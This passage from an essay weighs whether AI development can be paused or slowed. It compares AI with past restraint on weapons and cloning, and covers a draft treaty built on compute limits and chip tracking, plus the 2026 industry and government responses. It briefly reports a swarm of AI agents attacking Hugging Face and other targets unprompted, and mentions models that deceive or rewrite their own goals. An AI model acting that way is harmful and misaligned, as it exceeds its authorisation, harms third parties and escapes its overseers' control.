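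In 1974, leading biologists tried something more modest when they asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that let most of the work resume but still barred the most dangerous experiments. Asilomar is the closest of these cases to what the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted, but the scientists acted before there was a biotechnology industry to object.

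### How AI compares

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Cloning and heritable editing | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did people give up? | Great military power, for the states that stayed out | Weapons of doubtful military use | Little money in the short term | Large profits and perhaps military power |
| Can outsiders see the work? | Often: tests and large plants | Hardly: it looks like ordinary research | Hardly, before a birth | Data centres, yes; what they are computing, much less |
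| Do people agree on the harm? | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Are private firms involved? | Mainly as state contractors | Hardly | Some clinics and laboratories | They lead the work |
| How long has restraint lasted? | Since about 1970 for most states | Since 1975, with a huge secret breach | Since the late 1990s, with one famous breach | No general pause yet |

AI is the hardest case in most of these rows. Private companies lead its development and already earn money from it, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. Progress towards a slowdown is also recent. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) dealt with commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made that September. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the AI race could be even harder than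 negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

The comparison on visibility is more mixed. AI Impacts notes that a half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognise, whereas a data centre training an AI model may look like one updating a search engine. But frontier training needs far larger facilities than a secret germ laboratory does, so inspectors have somewhere to start.

AI Impacts also raises a problem that the table leaves out. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so a country that builds fewer of them is safer even if its rules are imperfect. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, rules that worked only as well as those for nuclear power would not be enough. This is a serious problem for a permanent ban but less so for a pause meant to buy time, since even an imperfectly enforced pause could delay the dangerous system.

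### The objectors' best reply

The best historical case for the objection comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), three founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that countries can easily restrict a technology when something else does the job almost as well. A country without nuclear power, for example, can burn coal or gas. They say the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. They accept human cloning as a counterexample but do not think it proves much, because cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, while AI would give one almost at once.

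People who argue that AI progress cannot be stopped point to failed attempts to control earlier technologies. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within about five years.

This reply convincingly explains why Grace's examples from medicine and energy apply poorly to AI, and AI Impacts' doubts about who could have collected the money support the same conclusion. Nuclear weapons fit Mechanize's argument less well, since most of the states that considered building them never did. But many of those states had American protection as a partial substitute. The United States and China are much closer to the position of the Cold War superpowers than to Sweden's, and neither superpower gave up its bombs. The nuclear precedent suggests that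 the leaders will keep most of the technology, limit a few of its most dangerous forms and persuade others to stay out.

Objectors can add that states limited nuclear and biological weapons only after building them. That is true, but it does not apply to human cloning or to the many countries that never built a bomb. The point may even favour a pause. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than they can prevent the spread of an existing technology, because copying takes far less skill and money. A pause on larger models would apply to systems that nobody has built yet, though it would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

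Historical examples are unlikely to settle this. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) concludes that the main disputes about AI's future are really philosophical disagreements about how technology changes. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, rejects total determinism and argues that societies can favour some technologies over others. The two sides disagree less about a pause. Barnett and colleagues concede that delaying or regulating a technology "may be possible" and deny only that people can forgo it entirely. If they are right, a permanent halt will fail, but a pause or a slowdown could still work.

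### A pause that never ends

In 2023, two years before the Mechanize essay, Matthew Barnett argued that a pause on AI might last too long. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose open-ended legal restrictions that held back advanced AI for more than ten years. He distinguished past moratoriums that were soon lifted, such as the one before Asilomar, from those that became lasting bans, such as the one on human cloning. Germany's suspension of nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident was supposed to last three months, but it became part of a complete phase-out.

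Barnett expected an AI pause to go the same way because he saw no method of proving a new system safe. Like Hassabis, he worried that computing power would build up during a long pause, and he thought governments would hesitate to lift the pause for fear of a sudden jump in AI's abilities. He also thought a ban would become harder to enforce as chips and training methods improved. He believed that keeping a ban in place for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, which he did not think the evidence he had could justify.

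These are serious arguments against an indefinite halt, but like Cowen's fear of an endless delay, they apply only if governments could impose a pause. Grace found the idea that AI research might never restart so wild that she suspected she was missing part of the reasoning. The strep A rule gives Barnett some support here, because the FDA took 26 years to withdraw it, by which time the products it was written for had left the market.

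How a pause would end therefore matters. The biologists at Asilomar could replace their moratorium because they had agreed on precautions that let most of the work go on. The superintelligence statement that Hinton signed requires a scientific consensus on safety, which is a harder test. If Barnett is right that nobody can prove a system safe, reaching that consensus could take a very long time. A fixed end date would lower the risk of a pause becoming permanent, but Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium had an end date and was still followed by a permanent phase-out.

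## Whether a slowdown can be agreed and checked

The third step of the inevitability objection is that no verifiable agreement on AI is within reach. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly violated it for nearly two decades, so anyone who proposes an agreement on AI has to explain its verification, meaning how each party would check that the others were complying.

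### What an agreement would have to limit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Like Yudkowsky, they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they want a halt that might last decades. The United States and China would lead the halt through a joint council and press other countries to join.

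The draft mainly limits compute, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. People could keep using existing AI models.

Inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips. These are expensive and specialised and come from a concentrated supply chain, so governments could track new ones from the factory. They would have to find existing ones through sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and spies. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to these facilities to make sure the chips were running old models and not training new ones.

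A rough calculation shows why the draft sets such a low limit on private chips. Assuming an H100 runs at half its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, sixteen of them would need two weeks to reach the level that requires approval and four years to reach the banned level. About 260 could reach the banned level in three months. They would fit in a modest server room and cost roughly $8 million at the price Scher and colleagues give. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 26,000 chips for the same three months, which is much harder to hide. Inspectors can therefore rely less on the size of data centres to detect violations when the limit is stricter.

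Limiting chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. They would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes it easier to cheat on the agreement. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

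Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. Because the chips would still exist, a country that openly broke the agreement might build a dangerous system before others could react. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and accept them only because they consider the danger of extinction so high.

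The draft is good evidence that a checkable agreement is technically conceivable, but no evidence that governments would sign one. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist. Much of the draft's intrusiveness comes from its aim of stopping superintelligence everywhere for decades. An agreement to delay the largest training runs for a year could allow more private chips and might not need to ban research, because a year's improvement in algorithms would not undo the delay.

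### What limits on compute would miss

That last point depends on how fast algorithms improve. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had been the main source of recent gains in ability, and that outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable in the world when they came out.

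When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, it described a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute as a starting point. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based on that figure alone could miss capable models, and that the company had recommended 10²⁵ since June.

In backslashN's Shortform (2026), a LessWrong user called the figures "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on checking compute, since hidden chips might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's claim covers most Claude models, not all, and that the strongest ones may well have used more compute.

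The disclosure weakens the draft treaty less than it weakens the California threshold, because the treaty's ban begins at a hundredth of the compute. The rate at which training becomes more efficient is more worrying. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁴ in about four years. If it falls tenfold a year, the same drop will happen in two years. A limit on compute alone would therefore work for a while and then fail, unless the parties kept lowering it.

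But inventing better algorithms takes compute too, since researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, if AI systems multiply research labour by ten, progress is ten times as fast when compute also grows tenfold, but only about 3.5 times as fast when regulators hold research compute fixed. A cap would therefore remove most of the acceleration. Tadepalli favours such a cap, and Kaplan also regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Regulators would have to limit all of a company's research computing, not just its largest training run.

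OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring the models instead. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so it falls as models improve. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw ways companies could get around it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the objections: companies could put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, or use the wait to find better training methods. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

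### Inspectors inside companies

If no single number measures progress, someone has to inspect the work being done. Anthropic has begun to let outsiders inspect its work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposes to track how much of its AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee those systems, and how it divides its compute.

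The first results are mixed. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers. METR could still disclose the removal and describe what was missing.

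This arrangement lets a trusted evaluator check a company without revealing the company's methods. It would do much less to reassure a rival government, which would have to trust an American organisation's findings. An agreement between the United States and China would need inspectors whom both sides accepted, or a separate set for each side. States sometimes admit foreign inspectors, as they do for nuclear inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but AI companies would have to show them commercial secrets worth billions of dollars.

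### What companies and governments did in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further, calling on 12 September for an immediate slowdown. He proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Elon Musk answered "Dario is right" within hours and that Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps.

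By early December the results were as follows.

| Measure | State of affairs | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | At work since the autumn | Anthropic, by its own promise |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Advocates similar steps across the industry, in Amodei's description | No sign of a legal duty in that description |
| Slower work at Anthropic and OpenAI | Both companies say they have slowed | No: each can speed up again |
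| Amodei's five principles for a law | An outline, published in November | No |
| US–China incident hotline and talks on AI risks | Announced in September, present status unclear | It concerns reporting, and sets no limit on development |

The companies that slowed down did give something up. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, partly to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed "at a real competitive cost". These delays are short, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much difference they made. Even so, two fierce competitors each chose to go slower than they could have, contrary to the simplest version of the race argument.

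### The resistance

Politicians in Washington objected at once. On 14 September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The next day House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) also reports a milder comment from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted companies held accountable but thought it important to stay ahead of China.

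Johnson was arguing against something Amodei had not proposed. Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The argument about China would apply only to a slowdown that used up most of the American lead. To regulate themselves, companies need to be able to agree on a pace, which American competition law may forbid. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit is a much greater obstacle to voluntary coordination than to a law that sets the same limit for everybody.

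China's government was just as hostile. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American debate "fear-mongering". As Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei's essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while urging his own government to keep it behind, which gave Chinese officials reason to distrust the offer even if they took AI's risks seriously.

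Yet later the same month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, and their governments announced the hotline and the talks on AI risks. As predicted, they did not agree to a slowdown, but they did agree to these smaller measures within weeks of both dismissing the whole discussion.

The most considered Chinese reply came on 2 December at a forum in Hong Kong hosted by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore (谢, 2026, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*). The *South China Morning Post* reported the panel debate the next day. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold it back over one concern or another. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested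 interests, to set the pace.

They were open to some limits. Gao thought restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026). Gong wanted to require companies to report incidents, and suggested that the two countries agree on what counts as an AI accident so that the hotline could start working. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits set for it.

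These men are advisers and do not decide Chinese policy. Their remarks are strong evidence against an early agreement on a general slowdown, but are more encouraging about a narrow agreement on systems that improve themselves, the danger that worries Amodei most. The two sides still have a great deal to settle before even a narrow agreement, and Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting when both countries attended a summit in Shenzhen in November.

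### Amodei's case against a pause and for a slowdown

Amodei has given different reasons at different times. In September he argued that slowing down would not have been desirable in 2023. He said it had "made little sense" then because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later ones.

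*The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". It argues that if one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would continue and there would be no way to make them stop. It sees room only for a slight moderation, in which the democracies could deny their rivals chips and use some of the resulting lead to be more careful.

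By September he wanted much more than a slight moderation, and gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. Neither reason makes an agreement with China easier to reach or check, but both raised his estimate of the danger. He therefore valued a slowdown more and became willing to try something he had considered close to hopeless.

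*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still describes stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. In the same passage, he says AI companies must "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

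Amodei's first two reasons also count against a slowdown. If companies spread three years of progress over four, they finish a year later, as they would after a one-year pause. In both cases, patients wait an extra year for new medicines, and a rival that keeps its pace gains a year. Amodei hopes for "even an extra year or two", which is longer than the six months that the signatories of the 2023 letter asked for. He can answer that export controls would protect the American lead during a slowdown, but they would also protect it during a pause of the same length.

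His third reason does favor a slowdown over a pause if safety work needs a steady supply of new models to study. But he also calls the current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and researchers could keep studying them during a pause. A slowdown also lets companies keep earning, is easier for governments to accept, and avoids a sudden jump when it ends. But it is harder to check, because an inspector can more easily establish whether a company has started a forbidden training run than whether it is making progress at three-quarters of its natural speed.

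Amodei has a reasonable case that a slowdown would be easier to bring about than a pause, and a weaker case that a pause is infeasible. An indefinite worldwide halt may well be infeasible, but a pause of a few months among American companies looks like a version of his own second step, given what he says about their lead and their willingness to coordinate.

### From "unlikely" to "pointless"

A binding agreement to slow AI was still a long way off in December 2026, which supports the objectors on this point. The fifth step of the argument is whether that makes it pointless to ask for one.

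Grace's main reply, as with commercial incentives, is that the quantities are finite. A cost too small to stop developers can still slow them down, and delays vary in length. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They regard both outcomes as failures because they want decades. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so by his standard the second outcome would be a success.

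She also complains of a double standard. People who worry about AI will devote their careers to making it safe, even though nobody knows how, yet they dismiss slowing it down at the first obstacle. The difference is partly justified, because a small team can make progress on a technical problem without anyone's permission, while a slowdown needs the consent of people who expect to lose by it. But every developer that could cause a disaster also has to adopt the safety method, and if it is expensive, the same competitive pressures will discourage them from adopting it.

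Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, treats restraint as an ability that a society can have more or less of. In a 2025 series of essays, he called this ability "capability restraint" and applied the term both to a single company forgoing a risky training run and to an agreement among countries. In his view, its feasibility depends partly on things people can improve, such as evidence about how dangerous a system is. AI itself might help with forecasting and verification. Amodei's change of mind after the Hugging Face incident fits this view, although Trump and the Chinese Foreign Ministry had also heard about the incident and were unmoved.

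Predictions that AI progress cannot be stopped can also help to make themselves true if many developers believe them. Two developers in a stag hunt may race simply because respected people keep telling both that nobody will stop. Scher and colleagues note that Musk has explained his part in the race by saying that superintelligence would come even without him. Hinton used to console himself with much the same thought.

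A forecast that no agreement will be reached in the next two years may still be a sound reading of the evidence, and a remark by one blogger or economist will hardly change what the Chinese government does. False optimism is also dangerous, because a careful developer that stops because it wrongly believes others will follow may hand the lead to a careless one. The self-fulfilling effect matters most when the forecast comes from someone whose own decisions affect the outcome. When the head of an AI company says that a pause is infeasible, rivals learn something about what that company intends to do.

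A company that does not trust its rivals can still promise to pause under inspection if they do the same, and say publicly what evidence of a pause it would accept. It can make this offer without expecting them to agree, and it loses very little if they refuse.
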